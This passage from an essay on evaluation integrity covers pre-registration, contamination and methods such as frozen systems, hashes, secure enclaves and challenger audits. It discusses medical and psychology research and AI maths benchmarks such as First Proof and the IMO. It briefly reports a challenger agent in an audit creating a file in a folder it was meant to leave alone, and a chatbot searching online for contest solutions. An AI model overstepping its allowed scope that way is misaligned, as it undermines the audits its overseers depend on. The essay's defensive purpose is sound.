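Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far from the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 earlier papers had not specified a primary outcome.

Other things changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. They could rule out some other explanations. Later trials were no more likely to compare the drug with an active treatment instead of a placebo, and drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25, which should have favoured positive results. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because a new drug adds less when patients are already well treated. The institute had also become more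 closely involved in running its trials.

Later investigators may also have chosen harder targets. By a rough sorting of the outcomes in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used an intermediate measure, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Lowering someone's blood pressure is easier than showing that they live longer. But the gap in success rates remains among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. Of these, 7 of the 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

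Funding for twelve of the 25 registered trials began in 1996 or earlier, before the registry existed, so their investigators must have registered them partway through rather than in advance. The investigators may still not have known the results when they registered, since large trials usually conceal who received the drug until the end, but the registry entry alone does not prove this.

### Registered Reports in psychology

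Some psychology journals go further with Registered Reports. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, checked whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 randomly chosen standard papers. They did in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

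The 96% would be suspicious even without the comparison. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If psychologists tested only true hypotheses and always met that aim, about 80% of their studies would succeed.

It is less clear how much of the gap the format explains. Scheel and colleagues suggest that it reduces both the selective publication of successes and the flexible analysis that produces false ones. But psychologists may also prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt, including attempts to repeat surprising studies, and those would fail more often in any journal. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two standard papers and still found that the Registered Reports supported their hypotheses less often. Matching helps, but it can't account for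 how confident the researchers privately were. Parapsychology had a prototype of the format long before mainstream psychology did, and *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reports that those papers also contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

Pre-registration alone seems to do less than a full Registered Report. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies that had no registered plan. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects among the pre-registered studies, but found neither. One possible reason is that a journal can still reject a pre-registered study for finding no effect. Much of the benefit of Registered Reports may therefore come from the journal's promise to publish or from reviewers' scrutiny of the plan.

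*Scientific reform* argues that a proper experiment would randomly assign scientists to register their plans or not, then track the success of their theories. It concludes that firm causal claims are practically impossible.

### When nobody compares the plan with the paper

In the autumn of 2015, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard requiring authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. For each trial, the team found the outcomes that the investigators had specified before the start and looked for them in the paper.

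Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) broke the standard. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's authors had declared the change, and they declared two late additions to their own study.

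The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, none of them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*. Some editors defended the discrepancies, arguing for instance that switching an outcome was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, which is little work compared with running one, but evidently neither the editors nor the reviewers had done it.

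Psychologists had similar trouble. Claesen and colleagues examined the first papers to earn a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*, which had not reviewed the plans. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans because four were too hard to identify among drafts and unlabelled files and seven lacked basic details such as the sample size or the analysis. Of the 27 studies left, two followed their plan and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had deviations that were not fully disclosed, most often in the analysis or in the rules for excluding participants.

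Many of these deviations were probably harmless. One team that disclosed its deviation had recruited 81 children instead of 80. But a reader who sees only the badge can't tell a small change like this from a new analysis that the result depends on. Practice elsewhere may not be much better. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only 28% of the papers either followed their plan or disclosed every deviation.

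A researcher can also register a plan after the data are in, and the plan's timestamp does not show whether the results came later. Investigators added many of the older heart trials to ClinicalTrials.gov only after publishing the results. Claesen and colleagues had hoped to count how many psychologists registered during or after data collection, but gave up because they couldn't do it reliably.

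The most embarrassing case was a paper that promoted pre-registration. In 2023 John Protzko and 16 co-authors, including Brian Nosek, head of the Center for Open Science, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that rigorous methods could make new findings in social science highly replicable. Their evidence came from 16 new findings, which had a replication rate of 86%. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' attitudes to pre-registration, cites the result as a sign that such methods work.

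Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, examined the project's records and found that the authors had originally planned to study whether merely investigating an effect makes it weaker. The authors had not registered the analyses of replicability, although the paper stated that they had. After an investigation of more than seven months, the journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) lists several faults, including that people who already knew the data chose the measures and analyses. The authors accepted the retraction because their statements about registration were wrong, but disputed the other charges.

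In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, describes looking for the registered plans of the project's pilot studies and finding only a handful. The project's files were online, so a reader could have discovered this earlier, but it would have taken many hours. The word "preregistered" had reassured people who never opened the plan. A dated plan is useful only if someone compares it with the report, so organisers of AI tests should decide in advance who will do this and how long they will have.

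### What to register before an AI test

An AI company has at least as much freedom as a psychologist, and a new attempt costs the company far less than new participants cost the psychologist. A useful plan would cover the following.

| What to register | What an entrant could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Try several versions and name only the best |
| Prompts, including follow-up messages | Reword a question until the answer looks right, then show the last wording |
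| Tools, including web and file access | Present a literature search as unaided reasoning |
| Number of attempts and the method for choosing the final answer | Run fifty and show one |
| Stopping rule | Continue until something works |
| Scoring and the choice of graders | Call a partial answer a solution once it is clear that nothing better will come |
| Treatment of timeouts, crashes and refusals | Discard bad runs as technical faults |

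Live evaluations have an advantage over psychology here because an entrant that registers its plan before the organisers release secret problems can't have seen any results. But with an old open problem, a company could try for months and then register a plan for the run it already knows will succeed.

The number of attempts matters most. Suppose a system solves a problem in 20% of its runs. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once in ten runs 89% of the time. Given ten such problems, it would solve about two with a single attempt at each and about nine with ten attempts at each. (This assumes that the runs are independent. A system that always solves the same two problems and never the other eight gains nothing from repetition.)

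If one system succeeds in 20% of its runs and a much better one succeeds in 80%, the better system is four times as likely to succeed in a single registered attempt, so a success is fairly good evidence of ability. If each company can instead make ten attempts and report the best, the better system will almost always have a success to report, but the weaker one will too 89% of the time, so a reported success is almost no evidence of which system produced it.

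If the system chooses among its own answers without seeing the official solution, the extra attempts are just additional computation. When staff choose the answer, as they did for some of OpenAI's answers in the first round of First Proof, readers need to know how many attempts the system made.

The same thing can happen with whole models, as with the 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena that Cruz and Aji mention. Even if all 27 had been equally good, random variation in visitors' votes would have made some score higher than others. The highest of 27 such scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value. If the variants differed in quality, the developer probably picked one of the better ones, but its published score would still tend to be too high. A fresh test of the chosen variant would remove this bias, and a register of all 27 would at least have let readers allow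 for it.

Cruz and Aji also recommend that organisers state in the rules when an entrant may retry a failed call and how they will score a timeout. Organisers should also either make the model's output deterministic or fix the number of runs and the method for combining them.

First Proof's second round shows why a pre-registered plan should cover the treatment of failures. On Problem 6, repeated OpenAI server errors outlasted one system's time limit, and it returned nothing. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, running on its own, answered the same problem on a separate retry, and the referees judged that answer essentially flawless. Princeton's Momus also had technical faults, which its developers say corrupted at least four calls, and the referees graded its output as it stood. Abouzaid and colleagues disclose all of this and leave the missing entry blank instead of counting it as a failure. Each decision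 is defensible, but their published rules for entrants did not cover failed calls, and how such calls are handled affects the comparison between systems.

Before the test, the organisers required every entrant to agree that they could publish all its output, logs and code, so no one could withdraw after a bad result. This is close to the most valuable part of a Registered Report, the commitment to publish whatever the result.

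### Registering how hard the problems are

People tend to change their opinion of a problem once a machine has solved it. Sceptics may then call it routine, while a company may call it profound. To guard against this, First Proof's organisers asked those who wrote each second-round problem to pre-register a statement of how novel their argument was, how it worked and how difficult they thought the problem was.

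Richard Schwartz, who set the problem about Möbius bands, wrote that if an AI found a correct solution unlike his own, "I will be wildly impressed." All three correct solutions followed his published argument. Because he had stated this standard beforehand, nobody could accuse him of inventing it to belittle the result.

Most authors estimated difficulty by how long the problem had taken them, but this poorly predicted how the AI systems would do.

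| Problem | Time the authors reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes | About two weeks, at a third of working time | No system made substantial progress |
| 6, on lattices built from trees | Four to five months, on and off | Two of the three answers were essentially flawless |
| 7, on a newly defined complex of matchings | A few hours | All four systems solved it |

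The estimates also depend on what a person already knows. The example for Problem 1 took several days to find, but a referee thought an expert who knew certain recent papers could find it in a few hours.

Only Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who wrote Problem 8, gave odds for an AI system. They put the chance that an advanced system would find the right answer and construct the required map at 60–70%, and the chance of a clear and correct verification at 40–50%. None of the four systems passed. If the second figure applies only to systems that got through the earlier steps, the forecast implies a 24–35% chance of complete success. At 24%, four independent systems would all fail about a third of the time, so four failures are weak evidence that the forecast was too generous. The evidence is weaker still because three of the systems relied mainly on the same model and so were not independent. One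 problem is too few to judge the forecast, but a few dozen such forecasts would be informative.

The statements became public on 10 June, with the results. Readers therefore have to take the organisers' word that the authors wrote them before the test. Publishing a hash of the ten statements in May would have let readers check this themselves.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues make pre-registration part of a full audit, the Discovery Certification Protocol (September 2026). The protocol applies to AI agents that run experiments and produce something measurable, such as a faster program. If an agent runs 87 experiments and then presents a high-scoring program, the experiments may have led to it, or the same model might have written an equally good program without them.

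1. Before the run, the claimant registers the task, model, starting information, tools, budget, baseline, scoring and statistical analysis. The registration also includes the rules for stopping and for choosing the final output.
2. The agent does its work while a gateway records every web page it receives. The agent's final output is fixed before anyone reveals its score.
3. Evaluators score the output on sealed data. It has to beat the baseline by a margin that the claimant registered.
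4. Fresh copies of the same model, called challengers, try to match the score. They receive the starting information and all the web pages that the first agent saw, but none of its experimental results. They may use any valid method, and a single success refutes the claim.
5. As an optional further test, evaluators return to a saved point in the work and start new runs in pairs. One run in each pair receives true experimental results and the other receives neutral messages. The difference shows how much the feedback helped.

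In the main audits, 96 challengers tried and none succeeded. If each had a chance *p* of success, the probability of 96 failures would be (1 − *p*)⁹⁶. This falls to 1% when *p* is about 4.7%, so the evaluators can say with 99% confidence that a challenger's chance of success is below 4.7%. They cannot say that it is zero, because a method that works 1% of the time would still fail for all 96 challengers in 38% of audits.

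The protocol also deals with best-of-ten reporting. If the claimant's procedure makes *k* candidates and keeps the best, each challenger may do the same, and the whole search counts as one attempt. Otherwise, if each candidate has a chance *p* of success, the claimant's chance would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ while each challenger's would be only *p*.

One audit used data on the resistance of yacht hulls. The agent measured the performance of eight versions of a prediction program, predicted the performance of six more, and used the results to estimate the effect of each design choice. It scored 0.77, and the best challenger scored 0.46. But when Ning and colleagues ran the agent again with real measurements, it reached its earlier level in only 9 of 30 runs. Readers would not have learned this from a report of the first run alone. The comparison also somewhat favored the agent, because the evaluators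 inserted its eight measurements into its answer, while the challengers had none to insert.

Ning and colleagues changed some of their rules partway through and disclose when they made each change. In an audit that used data on dried beans, one challenger created an extra file in a folder it was supposed to leave alone, which made the audit inconclusive under the original rules. After seeing the challengers' scores, the team decided that the file was harmless and recorded a pass. It therefore labels the pass exploratory and prints the original verdict beside it. Most of the trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked had no such record of changes.

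Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves. No independent authority approved the registrations or countersigned the results, so they issued no formal certificates. They kept costs low by using cheap models on small tasks, and the database audit cost about $61 for 504 sessions. Auditing research mathematics would cost far more. The system from the University of California, Los Angeles cost about $4,800 to run on First Proof's ten second-round problems, so 96 repetitions would cost roughly $460,000.

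Pre-registration is meant to prevent selective reporting and addresses contamination only indirectly. An agent could find the solution on an obscure web page and still follow its registered plan exactly. The plan helps mainly by defining what to check. If a company has registered its prompts and tools, an auditor can check the logs for any hint or search that wasn't registered.

The challengers provide a more direct test. They are copies of the same model and receive the same web pages, so if the first agent had copied its answer from training data or from one of those pages, at least some challengers would probably find it too. But if a staff member secretly gave the first agent a leaked solution, the challengers would fail without it, and the audit would count their failure in favour of the claim.

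## What is gained by freezing the system and having the organisers run it?

A registered plan states which model a company will use and what its staff may do, but outsiders still have to trust the company to follow it. They need less trust if the company hands over a finished system before the organisers release the problems, and the organisers then run it themselves.

Once the system is frozen, the developer can't swap in a better model halfway through or tune the system to the problems, for example by training it on papers from the relevant field after the topics come out. If the rules also keep people away from the system during the run, staff can't reword a question, suggest another attempt or choose the best of several proofs. OpenAI did several of these things in First Proof's first round, and afterwards wrote that it looked forward to discussing "a more rigorous experiment and evaluation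 framework" with the organisers.

A freeze does nothing about solutions that leaked before F, or about later ones that the system can find on the web.

A company could try to freeze its own system by publishing a hash of the model's files before the problems come out. Others could then use the hash to check whether the files had changed, but not whether those files produced the answers, because the company could hash one model and run another. Organisers who hold the files can check them against the hash and run them, so they know what produced each answer.

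### The K Prize

The K Prize, a programming contest founded by Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, applied this idea strictly. Entrants had to submit their systems by 12 March 2025, and the organisers built the test only from GitHub issues reported after that date. An issue typically describes a bug, and the system had to change the project's code to fix it.

By the time the organisers could score the entries, programmers had fixed the bugs and published their fixes, so L had already passed. But no entry could have trained on the fixes, because F came before them. The entries also ran offline, so they couldn't look anything up, and nobody could help them. The contest therefore met all the conditions for an answer produced after a leak to count as clean. A few bugs may have resembled older ones, so even this design can't rule out a close equivalent from before March.

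The organisers announced the first K Prize result in July 2025. Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, a prompt engineer from Brazil, won $50,000 with correct fixes for about 7.5% of the issues. Leading systems were then scoring around 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that also uses GitHub issues. Contamination of the public benchmark may not explain the whole gap, because K Prize entries had to run on limited hardware, which excluded the largest models, and the new issues may have been harder. Konwinski planned to repeat the contest every few months and offered $1 million for the first open-source model to score above 90%.

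### First Proof's second round

The K Prize could require files that ran offline because it was a contest for small, open models. First Proof's organisers wanted to test the strongest models that mathematicians can use, and most of those run only on their developers' servers. So for the second round they froze the harness and let it call a model over the internet.

Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only code that called models that were publicly available by 28 May 2026. The code had to take all ten problems at once, return its answers within 24 hours without further interaction, and log the models' text inputs and outputs. Entrants could use as much computing as they liked.

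For each of the four systems, the organisers rented a fresh machine on Amazon's cloud, copied the code and problems onto it, ran the code, collected the answers and logs, and shut the machine down. Nobody else could connect to the machine, but the code could still send requests out because it had to reach the models and download papers. A dishonest entrant could in principle have used this to send a problem to a colleague and wait for a reply. This would have been risky, since the organisers had the code and logs and published both. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", whereas nobody had verified it in the first round.

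Each solution carried a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so the referees didn't know which system had written it. Two or three of the thirty referees reviewed each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. If a referee was unsure how serious an error was, the organisers suggested asking whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction themselves. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions. A correct and comprehensible proof passed even if it cited earlier work badly.

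The four systems returned 39 solutions, of which 17 passed.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 (1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9) | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 (1, 2, 6, 7, 9) | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 (1, 2, 6, 7, 9) | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 (7) | about $1,014 |

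Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. On Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, no system came close to a solution. ProofCouncil found some of the author's ideas, but not the most novel one, and reduced the rest to an inequality it couldn't justify. UCLA's system proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Momus's answer had two false inequalities on its first page.

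The unsolved problems may not have been the hardest. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said they were perhaps just further from published work in their direction and methods (quoted in a Chinese account of the results, 王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*).

UCLA's harness solved the same problems as the model it was built on, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil did better, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* says the best system got "six or seven" answers right, presumably because server errors prevented ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6. On the nine problems that both ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro completed, their results differed only on Problems 3 and 5, which only ProofCouncil solved. If the two systems were equally good, and each difference was equally likely to favour either one, both would favour ProofCouncil a quarter of the time. The organisers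 ran both systems under controlled conditions, but ten problems are too few to rank systems this close together.

Momus's score is harder to interpret. Momus had technical faults, and the choice of problems may also have lowered its score. The models that failed all ten problems in the April trials included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Momus's main model, but not GPT-5.5 Pro. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that can each solve half of all problems. If the setters keep only problems that the first solves and the second fails, the models will look very different despite being equally capable. The effect was probably modest here, because the trials led the organisers to drop only two candidate problems.

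Human grading also made a difference. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger et al., 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it. A critic accepted the proof for Problem 8, but the referees rejected it because it relied on a claim that its references didn't support. On Problem 3, the critic rejected every draft, yet the referees passed the result. On Problem 10, a critic that remembered earlier drafts accepted seven versions, while critics without that memory rejected all seven. The referees thought the final version still needed major revisions.

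Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that a newer UCLA system passed all ten second-round problems. But a model judged nine of these solutions complete, and the other was a partial result. The researchers distinguish these verdicts from expert validation. Ten passes under a team's own criterion are therefore not comparable to five passes from independent referees.

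Nature described the second round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The freeze and the referees support that description well, but no one outside the AI companies can fully verify that the problems were absent from the training data. The central idea of the proof for Problem 2 was already in a published paper.

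### The October round

The organisers tested five systems on ten new problems between 2 and 5 October 2026, again giving each 24 hours and no human input. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own and Siege, an Anthropic harness for Claude Opus 5.5. ProofCouncil returned with a mixture of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other two were MerLean, which used two OpenAI models, and Humanize, which used Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it.

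First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system, ignoring faults in citation and exposition. Humanize solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors.

OpenAI's score rose by two from the previous round, while ProofCouncil's official score rose by three, from six passes in June. First Proof describes both leading scores as rising by two. It may have credited ProofCouncil with Problem 6, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved without the server errors.

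The rise is probably real progress, though its size is uncertain. The October problems were different, and their official proofs could run to 12 pages instead of 8. The graders also scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and could give negative scores to encourage systems to stay silent when they had no good answer. For example, if a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost one, a system should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Siege left some problems unanswered.

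A freeze cannot rule out search-time contamination if a system can search the web, as ProofCouncil could in the second round, according to Schmitt and colleagues. Readers must then rely on the setters' secrecy and on whatever they can learn about the system's searches from the published logs.

ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's $36. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics if better results require spending on this scale.

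### Which model answered?

Running a harness on a clean machine doesn't freeze the model behind it. Every request to GPT-6 Astra goes to OpenAI's servers, where the company could in principle read the problem. Nothing in the reply lets outsiders check which model wrote it. A developer could secretly pass the request to a stronger, unreleased model or change the model between problems. Controlling their own machine also doesn't give the organisers control over tools that run on the developer's servers, such as a model's built-in web search.

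A developer would have to recognise the requests to favour its own entry. OpenAI could easily have done so in First Proof's second round, because it supplied the wording that surrounded each question. There is no evidence that OpenAI gave those requests special treatment, and the other results are slight evidence against it, because ProofCouncil and UCLA's harness called the same model and did at least as well as OpenAI's own entry. Secret human help at OpenAI's end is also unlikely, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took an average of about 39 minutes on the nine problems with recorded times. Those times don't rule out a stronger model, which could have answered as quickly.

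The simplest remedy is for the developer to name a version of the model and promise not to change it during the test. Cruz and Aji suggest adding consistency probes, in which the harness sends some questions twice. If a model converts 3/4 to 75% on Monday and to 0.75% on Tuesday, something may have changed. But many models vary their answers anyway, and a probe can't detect a substitution made before the first question. Cruz and Aji accept that version promises and time limits cannot reveal hidden routing or undisclosed tools.

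With an open-weight model, the organisers can publish a hash of the weights before the problems come out, then run the model themselves without the developer's servers, so the developer never sees the questions. Others can later download the same weights and repeat the test. In October, only Humanize used an open-weight model, which made it the easiest entry for outsiders to reproduce, but it was also the weakest. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, so for now evaluators who want this kind of check have to accept a much less capable system.

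With secure hardware, evaluators could check closed models too. In a secure enclave like the one in the *Double Blind Evals* pilot, the chip can sign a hash of the model it runs. If the developer published the hash of its frozen weights beforehand, evaluators could confirm that the same weights produced the answers, without obtaining the weights or showing the developer the problems.

| Remedy | Identifies the model that answered? | Hides the problems from the developer? | Suits closed models? |
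|---|---|---|---|
| Version promise | Only if the developer keeps its word | No | Yes |
| Hash of open weights, with organisers running the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if the chip and its keys are sound | Yes | Yes, but so far only tried on a small model |

Researchers are working on other methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. One approach is recomputation, in which a checker repeats part of a calculation on trusted equipment and compares the results. Another uses zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that an answer came from a committed model without revealing the model. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, which is a serious obstacle for the largest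 models.

### The LLM Olympiad proposal

In March 2026, Cruz and Aji proposed combining sealed tasks, frozen entries and a common harness in one event. Anyone could suggest tasks through an open call, but those who did could not normally enter a model in the same round. A small committee would select the tasks, put them in an encrypted archive with the scoring code, and publish the archive's hash. Developers would then freeze their entries, and the organisers would run every entry through the same harness.

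Entrants would know the rules in advance but not the type of task. This goes further than hiding the questions, because a developer who knows that a test involves extracting facts from incident reports can train for it without seeing the reports. A published syllabus would set out the formats, scoring and limits. In Cruz and Aji's example, the model has 30 seconds for each item and may write at most 1,000 characters. Research mathematics would need very different limits.

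The proposal separates models on their own from systems with tools. In the example syllabus, systems can search only documents supplied by the organisers, through a gateway that logs each request and allows three per item. This would prevent most search-time contamination, provided the model itself runs on the organisers' machines. A closed model on its developer's server could still use a tool without going through the gateway.

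Cruz and Aji therefore want separate leaderboards with different levels of assurance. Open-weight entries would run on the organisers' hardware and carry the stronger guarantee. Developers of closed models would give access to a named version on their servers and promise not to change it. Readers would then know that a high score on the closed leaderboard requires more trust. First Proof also plans to test open-weight and frontier systems separately in January 2027, but its reason is the large gap in ability between them.

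After the event, the organisers would release the tasks, the scoring code and the harness, so that others could look for mistakes. Mistakes in a test can hide large differences between models. In an example from Cruz and Aji, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics questions, but on a corrected version Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude.

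If the organisers find a bug in their own harness during the event, they would disclose it, fix it and run every entry again. This is fair to open-weight models, which can't have changed. For a closed model, the rerun is weaker evidence than the original run, because by then the questions have passed through the developer's servers. Cruz and Aji's freeze agreement forbids the developer from using them, but outsiders can't check whether the developer complied.

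The published hash would not show that every committee member had kept the tasks secret. Cruz and Aji want different people to choose the tasks, run the harness and write the report, so that no single group controls the whole process.

They outline a pilot with five to ten tasks of 100 to 500 questions each, scheduled to take roughly 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of testing. They present no results from such an event, so it isn't known whether enough people would write good tasks or whether the leading companies would agree to its terms.

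### PeerBench and scoring on request

An annual exam is little use to a developer who wants to test a model this week, so Wohnig and colleagues designed PeerBench as a continuous alternative. Contributors write private tests and programs to score them, and commit to both with a hash before sending the questions to the registered models. They keep logs of the answers, and participants register signing keys so that others can check who signed each record. When a test retires, the platform publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews, and anyone can compare them with the hashes.

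The commitment prevents a contributor from looking at the models' answers and then changing the test to favour one of them. A signed log shows only that nobody has altered it since the contributor signed it, so the contributor could still have recorded a false answer. Wohnig and colleagues hope to catch this kind of cheating through random inspections and comparisons between contributors. In the full design, participants also put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct.

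PeerBench's prototype scores a new model as soon as its developer asks, using tests that are already in circulation. The developer may have received those questions months earlier, when the platform tested one of its previous models. Wohnig and colleagues concede that the questions could have entered the new model's training data, so they treat its first score as preliminary until every test that was live before the model arrived has retired.

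They also describe a stricter arrangement in which developers would register for fixed dates. On each date, the platform would test all the registered models at once on unused questions, then retire those questions for good. This would protect better against contamination, but developers would have to wait, and contributors would have to supply a complete new test each time. The full design includes both kinds of scoring, but the prototype prioritises speed.

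It also matters whether the test is written before or after the model is built. Wohnig and colleagues argue that setters should write the test before a model's release to get the fairest score, because they then can't choose questions that favour or disadvantage it. The K Prize instead used issues that appeared after the entry deadline, so that nobody could train for them. The LLM Olympiad would offer much of both protections, because the organisers would seal the tasks before inviting entries and reveal them only after the freeze. However, they would have to keep the finished questions secret for several more weeks.

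### The cost of control

In First Proof's second round, renting machines for all the runs cost less than $35 and using the models cost about $9,100. Thirty specialists also had to read proofs that were often long and badly explained, and the organisers gave each specialist modest research funding. The organisers sought unrestricted donations from the companies whose systems they were considering, and received them from Anthropic and OpenAI. They disclosed the donations, avoiding the secrecy that caused so much trouble for FrontierMath, and didn't use the money to pay the people in charge. Organisers who depend on entrants for money could still find it awkward to offend them.

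The rule that entrants use public models also excluded some of the strongest systems. 王 reports that it kept out Google's Aletheia. On 20 May, eight days before First Proof's testing began, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. The June scores therefore measured what mathematicians could buy, as the organisers intended, and probably understated what the companies could do.

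Independent evaluators can test an unreleased model if its developer agrees. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a trial of five models on 68 open problems, which the evaluators had selected in advance for interest and difficulty. They allowed each model $300 per problem and required a formally verified proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Readers could not try that version at the time. GPT-6 Astra is now public, so they can repeat the attempts, but only OpenAI knows how much the released model differs from the one tested.

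## What do time limits and embargoes rule out?

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students attempt six problems over two days and write full proofs, each worth up to seven points. AI companies have attempted the problems every year since 2024, usually with unreleased models on their own machines, so the organisers could not freeze the systems or watch them work. The companies have instead cited how quickly their models finished. Olympiad officials have also asked companies to delay their announcements, which led to a public dispute in 2025.

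### Three days, then four and a half hours

In 2024 Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. Students get four and a half hours for each day's three problems, but Google's systems worked for two to three days, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Staff first translated the problems into Lean by hand. The main system, AlphaProof, then kept training during the contest on variations of the problems that it generated itself.

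F therefore came after the problems were released, and any contestant could have posted a solution by the third day, so the dates don't rule out contamination. The better reason to trust the result is that AlphaProof searched for Lean proofs and didn't read web pages.

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points, the threshold for a gold medal, with complete proofs of the first five problems and nothing for the sixth. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet or other tools. Google said its model kept to the same time limit. Both models read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

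Publicly available models at the time did much worse. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on contests soon after they take place, found that none reached 40% (less than 17 points) on the 2025 problems.

### When the clock starts

A time limit protects against contamination only if it ends the run before a solution leaks. If a session starts at time S and lasts at most T, a leak after S + T cannot affect the answers. A company that waits two days and then runs its model for four and a half hours has kept to the limit but is no longer protected, because a solution could leak during the wait.

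| Start of a 4.5-hour session | Public solutions that the limit rules out |
|---|---|
| With the students | Anything a contestant posts, since all of them are still in the exam room |
| As the students leave | Those that take more than 4.5 hours to appear |
| Two days later | Almost none |

The 2025 IMO problems spread quickly. Myers (2025) posted Lean versions of them in *IMO 2025 problem statements* at 03:40 UTC on 16 July. That was early afternoon on the second exam day in Queensland, where the contest was held. Contestants had known the first three problems since the day before.

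The first complete solution is harder to date. On 17 July Ralph Furman, who runs a mathematics website, wrote in the same discussion that he had rushed to test models "the moment the problems leaked". He said that models had become good at web search and that he knew no reliable way to stop them from finding the answers. He had seen the chatbot Grok 4 search online for the problem statement and solution. By that morning his site carried several models' attempts, with commentary. L was therefore probably no later than 17 July for at least some of the problems. For the first five it was certainly no later than 19 July, when OpenAI posted its proofs.

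OpenAI and Google said how long their sessions lasted but not when they began. About 76 hours passed between Myers's post and OpenAI's announcement, and the two sessions took only nine of those hours. There may have been little to copy if OpenAI ran its model on the first evening, but if it ran the model on 18 July, the claim that the model had no internet access matters far more than the time limit. No outside observer vouched for either company's run. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its proofs, and Olympiad graders marked Google's, but both groups saw only finished work.

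The proofs give mixed evidence about contamination. Readers commenting on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* said that OpenAI's model solved Problem 1 much as a person would, while Google's took a less intuitive and neater route. One of them wondered whether Google's training data included a nearly identical problem, though another thought the usual route was about as neat for most of the proof. Google's route suggests that its model didn't copy this year's solutions, but the model could still have used an older source. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions.

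Many people know the IMO problems before the exam. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each country may propose up to six problems, with solutions. The deadline for 2026 was 17 April, 89 days before the first exam. The national team leaders, who form the jury, received a shortlist on 10 July and had to choose the six exam problems from it by 15 July. According to *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), the graders, whom the IMO calls coordinators, also know the problems early because the marking schemes are ready before the exam.

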